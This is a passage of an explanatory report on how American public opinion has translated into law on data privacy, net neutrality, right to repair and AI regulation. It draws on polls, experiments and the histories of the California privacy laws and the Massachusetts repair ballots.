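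The question offered "less" and "the same" as alternatives, so people's tendency to agree with survey questions can't explain much of the majority. It included no trade-off, but people also choose privacy when they have to give something up. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) asked 1,003 adult citizens in June 2026 whether technology companies have a greater obligation to protect customers' privacy or to help the government fight terrorism and crime. Privacy was chosen by 62%, and helping the government by 20%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that in February 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expected it to become more secure. Route Fifty's *Data privacy emerges as a ‘core American value,’ expert says* (2026) reports that in a survey about personal data in government hands, 74% were worried.

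In 2023, 72% of respondents understood little or nothing about the laws that protect their data, up from 63% in 2019, and 67% understood little or nothing about what companies do with it. In those four years California's privacy law took effect and several other states passed their own, yet demand for more regulation did not fall. The thermostat account of opinion predicts that demand will fall after new laws only where people notice them. Most respondents lived in states without a privacy law, but the figures on knowledge suggest that many of the rest had not noticed theirs.

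The 81% figure also overstates the concern, because it combines people who were "somewhat" and "very" concerned. Only 42% were very worried about companies selling their information without their knowledge, and 29% thought privacy was not that big a deal. Concern about children's data reached 89%, and 85% said parents had a great deal of responsibility for protecting it. About six in ten said the same of technology companies, and fewer said so of government.

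### The privacy paradox

Researchers noticed early on that people who worry about privacy give their data away. In 2007 Patricia Norberg and colleagues named this gap between concern and behaviour the privacy paradox. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) describes one study in which 87.5% of people with high concerns about handing over details such as their name and address had signed up for a loyalty card with their real details.

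Some studies have measured how much people will pay for privacy. In a German experiment, people could buy a DVD from either of two online shops. The cheaper one charged a euro less but asked for date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for year of birth and favourite colour. Nearly everyone bought from the cheaper shop, although 75% had claimed a very strong interest in data protection. When the prices were equal, people showed no preference for the shop that asked for less, according to *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026). In an American survey, people rated Gmail's automated scanning of messages 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% would pay anything for an email service that did not scan messages. Among those who would, the median offer was $15 a year.

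The best-known experiment took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which in 2014 offered its undergraduates $100 each in bitcoin. To receive it, they had to choose a digital wallet, the software that holds the currency. The economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker used the sign-up process to compare what students had said about privacy with what they did. They asked for the email addresses of the students' friends and offered a randomly chosen half of the students a free pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy.

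Two other parts of the experiment involved no reward. The researchers listed the wallets in random order, and the order affected which one students chose, often contrary to their stated privacy preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information also made students more willing to give up data. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* that giving people notice and a choice, the basis of most American privacy rules, is unlikely to protect them. MIT students understand software better than most people, so ignorance probably doesn't explain their choices. But a friend's college email address is not very sensitive, and students may have trusted researchers at their own university with it.

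### What the behaviour is evidence of

Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, rejects the conclusion some commentators draw from the privacy paradox, that people don't really value privacy and legislators should ignore the polls. Surveys measure how much people value privacy in general, while experiments record whether one person thought it risky to give one piece of data to one recipient. The German shoppers may have been right that a shop bound by European privacy law would do them little harm with their birthday. If so, strict regulation helps explain why they sold the information so cheaply, and the low price is a poor argument for loosening the rules.

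He also separates wanting privacy for oneself from wanting it to be available to others. Someone with nothing to hide may still want the law to protect a woman hiding from a stalker. This part of his argument matters most for politics, because a privacy law sets rules for everybody, while a shopper who turns down a loyalty card changes only her own grocery bill. She can consistently take the card and vote for the law.

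Solove adds that nobody could manage their own privacy well even if they tried. Thousands of organisations collect data, and no one can foresee how they will combine it over the years, so he considers resignation a rational response. Many people seem resigned. In Pew Research Center's survey, 61% doubted that anything they did would make a difference.

Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, tested whether people give up data because an immediate reward tempts them or because they can't tell what will happen to the data. People who are tempted should value a way to bind themselves in advance, as some dieters do by keeping no biscuits in the house, while people who are uncertain should value the freedom to change their minds later. Participants in his online field experiment found flexibility more attractive, which supports uncertainty over temptation.

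These replies undermine the argument that using loyalty cards shows weak policy preferences, but they provide no evidence that the preferences are strong. A voter who wants a privacy law and a voter who has never thought about one would both take the pizza. A better test would give people a clear choice that requires almost no sacrifice.

### When refusing takes one tap

Apple ran something close to this test in April 2021. Until then, iPhone apps could read an identifying number that let advertisers follow a user from one app to another, unless the user found the setting that stopped it. Apple's new rule, called App Tracking Transparency, required each app to show a prompt with one button to allow tracking and another to refuse it.

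Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023) measured the effect in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, using data on about 30 billion advertising slots a day in 19 countries. In the United States, the share of iPhone advertising that companies could link to a trackable user fell from 73% to 18%. The table breaks down the change for two single days, weighting each user by the number of advertisements they saw.

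| Step | April 1, 2021 | March 31, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who were adults | 93% | 93% |
| Of those, had not turned tracking off for the whole phone | 79% | 54% |
| Of those, saw a prompt | None needed | 93% |
| Of those, agreed to tracking | None needed | 36% |
| Trackable users (product of the steps) | 74% | 17% |

On Android phones, where nothing changed, about 94% of users were trackable on both dates. iPhone owners are unlikely to care so much more about privacy than Android owners. Most of the gap probably comes from the effort it took to refuse tracking.

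Apple's wording contributed as well. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, showed 11,000 iPhone users in the United States and Britain either the prompt that Apple requires of other companies, which uses the word "track", or the friendlier one that Apple uses for its own advertising. Only 13% would have agreed to the first and 25% to the second, so most would not have agreed even with the friendlier wording. Two of the researchers work for Meta, which lost much advertising income to the rule and had reason to show that the prompt was unfair.

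Companies that sell advertising measurement report higher consent. Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* (2025) reports that rates have kept rising, and IT Brief UK cites AppsFlyer figures of just under 51% for France and 47% for Germany. These rates depend heavily on who is counted. If they cover only people who saw a prompt, they leave out everyone who had already refused tracking for the whole phone. Apps have also learned to ask when people are more likely to agree. Still, perhaps half the people who see the prompt don't mind being tracked, which is hard to reconcile with 81% being concerned.

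The refusals are good evidence that people want privacy and act on that preference when asked directly, much as a ballot measure asks them. They don't show that anyone would switch candidates over it.

### How California got its law

In 2017 the California legislature considered AB 375, which would have made internet providers get customers' permission before selling their browsing records. Congress had just repealed similar federal rules. Internet providers and large technology companies lobbied against the bill, and it stalled that September without a final vote. By June 2018 legislators had replaced its text with a much broader privacy law covering most large businesses, and both houses passed it unanimously.

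Polls can't explain this, since opinion had changed little in nine months. The difference was Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer with no background in politics. According to CapRadio's *How one California voter conquered the trillion dollar tech industry* (2018), he began to worry about data after talking to a Google engineer and decided that somebody should act. He wrote a ballot initiative with two allies and spent nearly $3.5 million to get it onto the November 2018 ballot. It would have let people learn what kinds of information businesses collected and sold about them and who bought it, and stop the sale, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Establish New Consumer Privacy Rights* (2018).

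Paid petitioners collected about 625,000 signatures. They were helped by newspaper reports in March 2018 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Google, Facebook, Verizon and AT&T were by some accounts prepared to spend $100 million against the initiative, according to IVN's *California Legislature Passes Most Sweeping Privacy Protection in Country* (2018). That is more than twice what the food and seed companies had spent to defeat GM labels.

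California lets sponsors withdraw an initiative until the secretary of state certifies it for the ballot, and in 2018 that deadline was June 28. Mactaggart offered to withdraw his initiative if the legislature passed an acceptable law by then. The schedule was tight because a bill has to be public for 72 hours before legislators can vote on it, according to *CA Legislative Compromise to Sweeping Data Privacy Ballot Initiative Takes Major Step* (2018), an alert from Manatt, a law firm with business clients. Legislators passed the California Consumer Privacy Act a few hours before the deadline, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *California passes landmark privacy legislation* (2018). The Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles* (2018) reports that the governor signed it less than two hours after the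 final vote and that sponsors withdrew three initiatives that week.

Companies disliked the act but had reasons to prefer it to the initiative. The initiative would have let people sue over any violation, while the act limited private lawsuits to certain data breaches. Legislators could also amend the act before it took effect in 2020, whereas changing the initiative would have needed a 70% vote in each house. Government Technology's *Major California Privacy Legislation and Ballot Measure Race Toward Looming Deadline* suggests that the ability to amend the act was a big part of its appeal to legislators. Manatt's *California Governor Signs Sweeping New Privacy Legislation* (2018) called the initiative "deeply flawed" and the new law more workable.

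The bargain is easier to follow with some arithmetic. Let p be the chance that the initiative passes. For the companies,

the bill is better if p × cost of the initiative + cost of the campaign > cost of the bill.

To take invented figures, suppose the initiative would cost the companies $1,000 million, the bill $500 million and the campaign $100 million. They should accept the bill if they think the initiative has more than a 40% chance of passing. If the bill gives Mactaggart 70% of what he wants from the initiative, he should accept it unless he thinks that chance is above 70%. At any chance between 40% and 70%, both sides are better off with a deal. At 45%, the companies would settle even though they would expect to win the vote.

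Very few voters would switch candidates over privacy. But on a ballot initiative every supporter's vote counts the same, however little they care, so a large, lukewarm majority makes passage likely enough to frighten opponents. The companies knew that a well-funded campaign could overcome an early lead, as one had against GM labelling in 2012, but they couldn't be sure of doing it again in the year of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. According to IAPP's *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature*, the law would never have passed without the three private citizens behind the initiative.

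The method needs a rich or well-organised sponsor who can threaten a ballot initiative and withdraw it. About half of US states allow citizens' initiatives, and there is no federal equivalent.

### Proposition 24

The legislature began amending the act within two months, and business groups pressed for larger changes in 2019. Mactaggart responded with a second initiative, Proposition 24, and this time took it to the voters, in November 2020. It set up a state agency to enforce privacy law, the first in the country, and gave people the right to limit the use of sensitive data such as their health, race or precise location. It also limited the legislature to amendments that further the law's purpose of protecting privacy.

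Proposition 24 passed with 56% of the vote, about 32 points below the 88% who had favoured a ballot measure to expand privacy protections in an October 2019 poll for the campaign. The gap was close to those for background checks in Maine and Nevada. Opposition advertising can't explain the drop, because there was hardly any. Mactaggart and his allies spent several million dollars, their opponents raised well under $100,000, and the large technology companies stayed out.

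Proposition 24's active opponents were mostly privacy and civil-liberties advocates. They included the American Civil Liberties Union's California branches and Mary Stone Ross, who had helped Mactaggart write the 2018 initiative. They objected that it left people to opt out company by company and let businesses charge more to customers who refused to share data. Consumer Watchdog and the state NAACP supported it, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, took no side. A voter who cared about privacy and looked to such groups for guidance would have found reputable ones on both sides, and the measure itself was 52 pages long.

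Even without a hostile industry, about a third of the electorate seems to have approved of the idea in a poll and then rejected the law. The poll came from the yes side and asked about a general goal, which probably made the drop look larger. But a measure that polls at 88% can lose 32 points and still pass, whereas support for GM labels in California was never high enough to survive such a drop.

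### Twenty-two state laws, mostly of one kind

Other states followed California, but most used a different method and passed weaker laws. Virginia passed the second comprehensive law in early 2021, within about two months of the start of its legislative session. David Marsden, the state senator who sponsored it, got the text from an Amazon lobbyist, Reuters reported that year. The law lets people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies get 30 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty.

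Most later laws copied this model. *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, put the number of state laws at 22 in June 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, and the consumer organisation U.S. PIRG graded the 19 laws that existed in early 2025, and gave eight of them an F and none an A. Both groups want much stricter laws and grade harshly, but the laws' common features are not in dispute. The model's weakest point is that people have to opt out of each company's practices themselves. Solove and the MIT experiment would lead us to expect that weakness.

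As with GM labels, majorities got their laws and companies influenced the content. Voters who can't describe the existing law are unlikely to notice whether the new one lets them sue. An industry that expects some law to pass has good reason to propose a mild one early, and legislators who adopt it can truthfully tell voters that they acted on privacy.

A few states have gone further. Maryland's 2024 law lets companies collect only the data they reasonably need to provide the service a customer asked for, and bans the sale of sensitive data. Vermont's legislature passed a bill the same year that would have allowed some private lawsuits. The governor vetoed it, citing the risk to businesses, and the state senate failed to override the veto.

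### Two federal bills and a third

In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have limited the data companies could collect nationwide, and no comprehensive privacy bill had ever got so far in Congress. The full House never voted on it. In April 2024 the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, Maria Cantwell, and the Republican chair of the House committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, agreed on a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act. The House committee cancelled its vote on that bill in June, minutes before the session was due to begin. Between the two attempts, Pew Research Center found that 72% wanted more regulation.

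Both bills ran into the same two disputes. The first was over preemption, or whether the federal law should override state laws. Companies saw little point in a federal law that left state laws in place, while Californians in Congress would not give up the protections their voters had approved. The only two committee votes against the 2022 bill came from California Democrats. That September, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a Californian, objected that the bill did not guarantee the same protections as her state's law. Proposition 24 thus helped block a law that would have protected people in the other 49 states.

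The second dispute was over who could sue. Democrats and consumer groups wanted people to be able to sue companies themselves, because regulators have too few staff to pursue most violations. Business groups pointed to Illinois, whose 2008 law on fingerprints and face scans allows private lawsuits and cost Facebook a $650 million settlement. Cantwell considered the 2022 bill's enforcement provisions too weak. House Republican leaders opposed the 2024 bill partly because it let people sue, and civil-rights groups turned against it when a new draft dropped its protections against discrimination.

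A poll majority does not help resolve either dispute. Someone who wants more regulation but knows little about current law can't tell whether a federal bill would strengthen or weaken their protection. Members of Congress could therefore block the bill while supporting privacy, and voters were unlikely to punish them. A deadline in California forced the two sides to settle the same question of lawsuits in a week, but in Congress both sides could accept having no bill, so neither had to compromise.

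In 2026 House Republicans tried again with the SECURE Data Act, which would replace the 22 state laws with one national standard. At a hearing in June, supporters called it a sensible extension of those laws and opponents called it a weak framework that favoured companies, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) lists a software industry association, a chamber of commerce and the Electronic Privacy Information Center among the witnesses. Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chair, argued that the United States was competing with China to innovate, not with Europe to regulate. The dispute over state laws has since spread to AI, where it has become sharper. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) counted 49 federal privacy bills by September,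 though the company sells compliance services and has an interest in a high number.

Concern is most widespread about children's data, and legislation on it has got furthest. In June the leaders of the same House committee agreed on an internet safety bill with provisions on privacy and data brokers, after changes meant to meet Democrats' concerns about state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). The House passed it soon afterwards. Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* reports that key senators had already come out against it because they thought it did too little to hold large technology companies accountable.

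## Net neutrality and right to repair: similar majorities, opposite results

Federal privacy bills failed because Congress did nothing, but on net neutrality the federal government acted against the wishes of about four voters in five. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers such as Comcast or Verizon must treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing sites or charging them for a faster connection. Right to repair is the principle that people who own a car, tractor or phone, and the independent shops they hire, should be able to get the parts, data and tools needed to fix it. A Consumer Reports survey released in 2022 found that 84% of Americans favoured requiring manufacturers to provide these. Most voters seldom think about either subject, but right to repair has won every time it has reached a statewide ballot.

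### A poll that let both sides speak first

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet service, adopted net neutrality rules in 2015 under a Democratic majority. By late 2017 it had a Republican majority, which planned to repeal them. The Program for Public Consultation's *Overwhelming Bipartisan Majority Opposes Repealing Net Neutrality* (2017) describes a University of Maryland survey of 1,077 registered voters, conducted in the week before the repeal vote. The survey used a method designed for subjects that people know little about. Respondents read a short briefing on what the rules required and what repeal would change. They then read the case for repeal and the case against, and rated how convincing each was before making a recommendation. Experts on both sides had reviewed the text to check that it was accurate and contained the strongest arguments.

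The argument for repeal was that the rules were unnecessary and stifled innovation, and that providers would still have to disclose any blocking or slowing. 48% found it convincing. The argument against was that repeal would let providers charge ever-higher fees and let big websites pay for speed and drive out smaller ones, which 75% found convincing. In the end, 83% opposed repeal and 16% favoured it, so at least 32% of the sample found the argument for repeal convincing but did not favour repeal.

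The program repeated the survey in March 2018 and added the FCC's defence of the repeal, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would protect consumers instead. A narrow majority, 52%, found this convincing, but opposition to the repeal did not fall, according to the program's *Overwhelming Bipartisan Public Opposition to Repealing Net Neutrality Persists* (2018). The third survey, in early 2022, asked about bringing the rules back.

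| Survey | Position | All | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Against repeal | 83% | 75% | 89% | 86% |
| March 2018 | Against repeal | 86% | 82% | 90% | 85% |
| January–February 2022 | For restoring the rules | 73% | 65% | 82% | 68% |

The 2022 figure comes from *Three-in-Four Voters Favor Reinstating Net Neutrality in Public Consultation Survey*, which suggests that status quo bias caused the drop. People who preferred to leave things alone would have sided with net neutrality in the first two surveys but against it by 2022. Some people may also have noticed that the internet still worked without the rules. Even so, almost three in four wanted the rules back after reading the arguments against them.

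This survey was an easier test for the majority than a campaign would be. Respondents read each argument once, after experts had checked it, whereas opponents of GM labels could repeat their claims on television for six weeks. The published wording also named neither party, so respondents got no cue from party leaders. Many of them had probably just learned what net neutrality was, so the survey shows what voters would think after a fair briefing, which most never get. It is good evidence that objections alone don't eliminate the majority, but it doesn't show that the majority existed before the briefing.

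### From the repeal to Condition 50

Meyer (2017) reported the first survey in *Americans Of All Stripes Strongly Want the FCC To Maintain Net Neutrality* the day before the vote, and called repeal almost certain anyway because Republican nominees led the commission. The commission voted 3 to 2 for repeal.

The FCC had received about 22 million public comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had generated 8.5 million in favour of repeal, and a college student had generated most of the rest against it. In Hill's account, politicians judge how much voters care by the effort they make, and the fake comments took none. They also gave the commissioners an easy reason to ignore the genuine ones.

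Congress can cancel a recent agency decision by a simple majority in each house. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to overturn the repeal, with every Democrat and three Republicans in favour. The other 47 Republicans who voted sided with the FCC, although 82% of Republican voters in the Maryland survey two months earlier had opposed the repeal. They evidently expected few of those voters to hold it against them. House leaders never brought the measure to a vote. Democrats won the House that autumn and later passed a bill there to restore the rules, with one Republican vote, but the Senate ignored it.

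Some states wrote their own rules. California's law, the strictest, nearly failed in June 2018, when an Assembly committee stripped out its central provisions. The chair relented within weeks, after activists and the press had made the vote notorious, and the governor signed the full version in September. Culpepper's work on quiet politics would predict this, since the providers did well in committee until the public started paying attention. The federal government sued immediately, and California held off enforcing the law until 2021. By then seven states and Puerto Rico had net neutrality policies, according to AP's *California's net neutrality law springs to life*.

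As soon as the law was enforceable, it led AT&T and Verizon to stop exempting their own video apps from customers' data limits, a practice that had put rival apps at a disadvantage, as van Schewick (2026) recounts in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*. She is a Stanford law professor and a longtime advocate of net neutrality.

In April 2024 the FCC, with a Democratic majority again, restored the federal rules by another 3–2 vote, but they never took effect. Communications law puts heavy duties on "telecommunications services", such as telephone lines, and light ones on "information services", and the commission had been moving broadband between the two categories as its majority changed. Courts had allowed this because a 1984 Supreme Court ruling required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overturned that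 ruling in June 2024. Two weeks later the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit put the new rules on hold, ten days before most of them were due to start, and on January 2, 2025 three judges unanimously struck them down, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025). A wireless trade association and a wider industry coalition had brought the case, according to Gibson Dunn's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC’s “Net Neutrality” Order* (2025). Because the judges decided what the statute means, a future Democratic commission can't restore the rules by another vote, and Congress would probably have to change the law.

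State laws survived the ruling, but the federal government has found another way to weaken them. A 2021 programme pays states to extend broadband to places without it, and California's share is $1.42 billion. The Trump administration added a term, Condition 50, under which a state may not enforce net neutrality, price or public-safety rules against any provider that takes the money. Van Schewick reads the condition as lasting fourteen years and covering everything those providers sell in the state, including mobile service. Five national companies, including Comcast, AT&T and Verizon, would get about 69% of California's grant.

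California took the money in November 2026 while disputing the condition (Johnson 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). A letter of objection from the state's utility regulator did not sway the agency that pays out the grants (Neenan 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*). It is not yet clear whether California can still enforce its law against its largest providers.

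### Two votes in Massachusetts

In 2012, Massachusetts voted on Question 1, which would require carmakers to offer independent repair shops the same diagnostic information and tools as their own dealers. Mechanics increasingly had to read a car's computer to find out what was wrong with it, and dealers had better access than independent shops. That summer the legislature passed a compromise law, too late to take the question off the ballot, and the carmakers mostly stopped campaigning against the question. About 86% of those who voted on it said yes. Committees on all three of that year's ballot questions spent a total of $9.6 million, according to the Massachusetts Office of Campaign and Political Finance's *Ballot question committees report $60.3 million in expenditures, the highest total ever* (2021).

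The legislature merged the two versions in 2013, and carmakers then agreed to follow similar terms nationwide. But the law left out most telematics, the data that newer cars send wirelessly to the manufacturer. The second Question 1, in November 2020, required manufacturers to put a standard system in cars from model year 2022 onwards so that owners and independent shops could read mechanical data through a mobile app.

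This time the carmakers fought the measure, and their committee spent $26.4 million, more than any ballot committee in the state's history. Supporters spent $23.9 million. The measure won with 75% of the vote, 2,599,182 to 867,674. That was 11 points below the 2012 result, so the carmakers' campaign may well have changed some votes, but defeating the measure would have required a further drop of about 25 points.

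### Why the carmakers' campaign failed

Money explains part of the contrast with GM labels. Opponents of Proposition 37 outspent supporters by five to one, while the carmakers outspent their opponents by only about 10%. But the carmakers spent about $7.60 for each vote cast on the question, roughly twice what the food and seed companies had spent per vote in California.

A well-funded yes campaign doesn't guarantee victory either. On the same Massachusetts ballot, supporters of ranked-choice voting, which lets people list candidates in order of preference, spent $10 million against their opponents' $8,476 and lost with 45% of the vote. Ranked-choice voting was unfamiliar and its benefit takes some explaining, and people could reject it without knowing any argument against it.

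Nearly everyone who owns a car has paid to have one fixed, so voters could picture what the measure promised, which was a cheaper repair or at least a choice of garage. Dealers in Massachusetts charged 36% more than independent shops for the same work, according to a 2020 market report that Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (2026) cite in *Closing Shop*. All three work for groups that campaign for repair laws, and one of those groups, iFixit, sells parts and tools, so the figure may be on the high side. Still, few drivers would have been surprised that dealers charged more.

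Opponents therefore could not use the cost argument that had worked against GM labels. Drivers already had some idea of what garages charge, and the yes side was promising savings.

The carmakers campaigned on danger instead. Much of the contest was about sensational claims that criminals would hack cars remotely, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, helped the carmakers by sending state legislators a letter warning about the measure. Some of the concern was legitimate. Telematics systems can collect sensitive information about drivers, including location, as the Center for State Policy Analysis (2021) at Tufts University pointed out, and the system the measure required was due in little more than a year. But carmakers were already collecting this data, which made it awkward for them to campaign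 on privacy.

The supporters had better messengers because more than 100 repair shops joined the yes campaign, and customers who wondered about the hacking claims could ask a mechanic. The mechanics stood to gain from a yes vote, as did the companies paying for the campaign's advertisements. Ballotpedia's list of top donors shows that six national trade groups and parts retailers, including AutoZone and O'Reilly Auto Parts, gave about $20.8 million of the $24.9 million the campaign raised. Tommy Hickey, who ran the campaign, said the result was "worth billions of dollars", according to Bloomberg Government's *Massachusetts Voters Give Auto Shops Access to Wireless Data*.

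The 2012 repair law probably helped as well, because supporters could present the new measure as an update to it. Opponents used the same law to argue that the measure was pointless. They said independent shops could already get everything they needed, and their spokesman called Question 1 a "data grab" by national parts chains, according to The Huntington News' *Massachusetts votes ‘yes’ on Question 1, expanding 2013 right-to-repair law*.

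An earlier state law can't have been essential, though, because Maine had none when 84% of voters approved a similar measure in 2023. Maine's voters have rejected other popular proposals, including background checks and photo identification, so the measure's own appeal must have been the main reason it passed.

The measure passed, but Massachusetts drivers did not quickly get what they had voted for. Carmakers sued within weeks, and a federal judge did not rule for the state until February 2025. In the meantime, Subaru and Kia switched off the wireless systems in new cars sold there rather than open them up.

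### Repair laws up to 2026

States have also passed laws covering farm machinery, wheelchairs and electronics. Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) lists eight states with repair laws, including Texas, California and New York. Texas and California rarely pass the same kind of law on contested issues. Techdirt's list omits Maine, and *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026), from the repair-shop trade group Tech Care Association, adds Connecticut and Kansas.

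Manufacturers have had some success in shaping the details of the laws. In 2022, New York's governor got the legislature to limit its electronics law to devices sold from mid-2023 before she would sign it. No state had enforced its repair law by September 2026, according to Karl Bode, a Techdirt writer who supports the laws. A private company, Acme Revival, filed the first lawsuits in Colorado, and it says that three equipment makers made it hard to get parts, tools and manuals.

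The most substantial federal step was a lawsuit against the tractor maker Deere & Company. The FTC and several states sued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, over Deere's restrictions on repairs. The Trump administration continued the case and settled it in July 2026. The settlement requires Deere to give farmers and independent mechanics, for ten years, repair resources that it had reserved for its dealers, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison scores win for farmers’ right to repair* (2026).

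President Trump had signed a memorandum on the "freedom to fix" a week earlier. It tells the Environmental Protection Agency to clarify which repairs people may make to a car's emissions controls, but does not address access to data. Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026), a law firm alert, concludes that the memorandum adds little to existing policy. CollisionWeek's *Trump ‘Freedom to Fix’ Memorandum Directs EPA to Expand Aftermarket Emissions Repair* (2026) reports that aftermarket groups and carmakers both claimed it as a win, which suggests that it settled little. Still, the president evidently saw value in associating himself with the phrase.

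### Who decided, and who stood to gain

Five appointed FCC commissioners and three judges made the main federal decisions on net neutrality. Voters can affect who sits on the FCC only by choosing a president, and someone who cared about net neutrality in 2016 or 2024 had to weigh it against every other issue in the election. In Massachusetts and Maine, voters decided on right to repair directly, so it didn't matter that few of them would have switched candidates over it.

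The popular side of net neutrality also lacked a sponsor like AutoZone. Large websites had lobbied for the rules, but their interest faded as they grew. Netflix's chief executive said in 2017 that the company was now big enough to get the deals it wanted from providers. The small companies the rules would protect had little money, and some did not exist yet. Parts retailers, by contrast, lose business every time a car has to go back to the dealer, and could expect to earn back the few million dollars they spent.

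Party officials also responded differently to the two issues. Republican and Democratic voters agreed on net neutrality, but Republican officials opposed the rules almost unanimously, and the FCC's three votes on them from 2015 to 2024 all split 3–2 by party. Right to repair has support among officials in both parties, perhaps because it appeals both to people who dislike large companies and to people who think they should be able to do what they like with their own property.

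Since all of these factors favoured repair, comparing the two national outcomes can't show which one mattered most. Events within each issue are more informative. California passed net neutrality without a ballot measure or a rich sponsor, because the party that supported it controlled the legislature. So a majority on an obscure issue can win without a ballot measure if the governing party already agrees with it and enough people are paying attention.

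Car repair in Congress is the opposite case. Its supporters have a trade lobby and allies in both parties, but no way to bypass legislators. The REPAIR Act, sponsored by Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, would give owners and independent shops the same vehicle data that manufacturers and their dealers have. A House subcommittee approved it by voice vote in February 2026, for the second Congress in a row, according to CollisionWeek (2026). In May the full committee put a much narrower version into a broader motor-vehicle bill and approved that bill 48 to 1. According to Collision Repair Mag's *Right to Repair*, the new text would write the carmakers' existing voluntary agreements into law and let the FTC enforce them. It would not require access to wireless data, which Massachusetts and Maine had voted for, and only tells the FTC to study the matter.

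The car dealers' association, NADA, is urging Congress to pass the narrow version and reject the full one. The parts retailers' groups object that a 2014 agreement does nothing about the cars people drive now. Meanwhile, 48 committee members can tell voters they supported the right to repair.

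## AI regulation: how firm the answers are

Polls find large majorities for regulating AI, as they did for GM labels, but far more people have heard of AI. In 2013 a quarter of Americans had never heard of GM foods. By the summer of 2026 only 5% had heard nothing at all about AI, and 79% had used it in the past month, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Few people polled about AI can therefore be wholly unfamiliar with it. They may still change their minds easily, or care too little about the issue to act on their opinions.

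### The headline numbers

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters conducted over the six days to October 5, 2026, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI (International Business Times, *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules*, 2026). In a survey by The Harris Poll and HarrisX for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI (MediaPost, *Poll*, 2026). *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), by Agsten and Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California, reports that 76% of respondents thought the government was doing too little.

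Two of the other pollsters hold political or policy positions. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, and *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates AI safety rules. YouGov asked a similar question in the spring.

| What people had to judge | Poll, sample and date in 2026 | Answers |
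|---|---|---|
| Whether government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,320 adults, June–July | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
| The same subject | Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2,980 adults, October | 76% too little |
| Whether AI should be more regulated | YouGov, 1,099 adult citizens, March–April | 48% "much more", 27% "somewhat more" |
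| Whether they want more or less regulation | Navigator Research (progressive), October | 66% more, 12% less |
| Stricter government regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters, October | Democrats 80%, Republicans 61% |
| A bipartisan agency to regulate AI | Harvard CAPS/Harris, voters, autumn | 74% in favour |
| Mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models, or no regulation | AI Policy Institute (advocate), 1,007 likely voters, June | 78% standards, 8% no regulation, 14% not sure |

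The last figure is the highest single total partly because its question offered the weakest alternative. AIPI described the absence of regulation as leaving all responsibility for illegal activity to users, a more extreme position than most opponents of AI laws take. The Harvard question has a similar but smaller flaw, since most people like the word "bipartisan". Annenberg's question is the best of the set because it offered "too much" and "about the right amount" on equal terms with "too little". That left little room for bias from people's tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, and 68% still chose "too little".

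### Rules, tests, pauses and bans

People who want more regulation want different things, and support falls as the measure gets more specific. In AIPI's survey, 71% favoured mandatory safety testing before companies release a model, and 13% opposed it. For a narrower proposal, federal testing of the most capable models for national-security risks, 59% were in favour and 23% were opposed.

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group known for a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate halt to advanced AI development until its safety is proven. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four positions on the pace of development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until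 someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The polls were a year apart and used different samples, but a pause probably loses about half its support when people can choose slower development instead.

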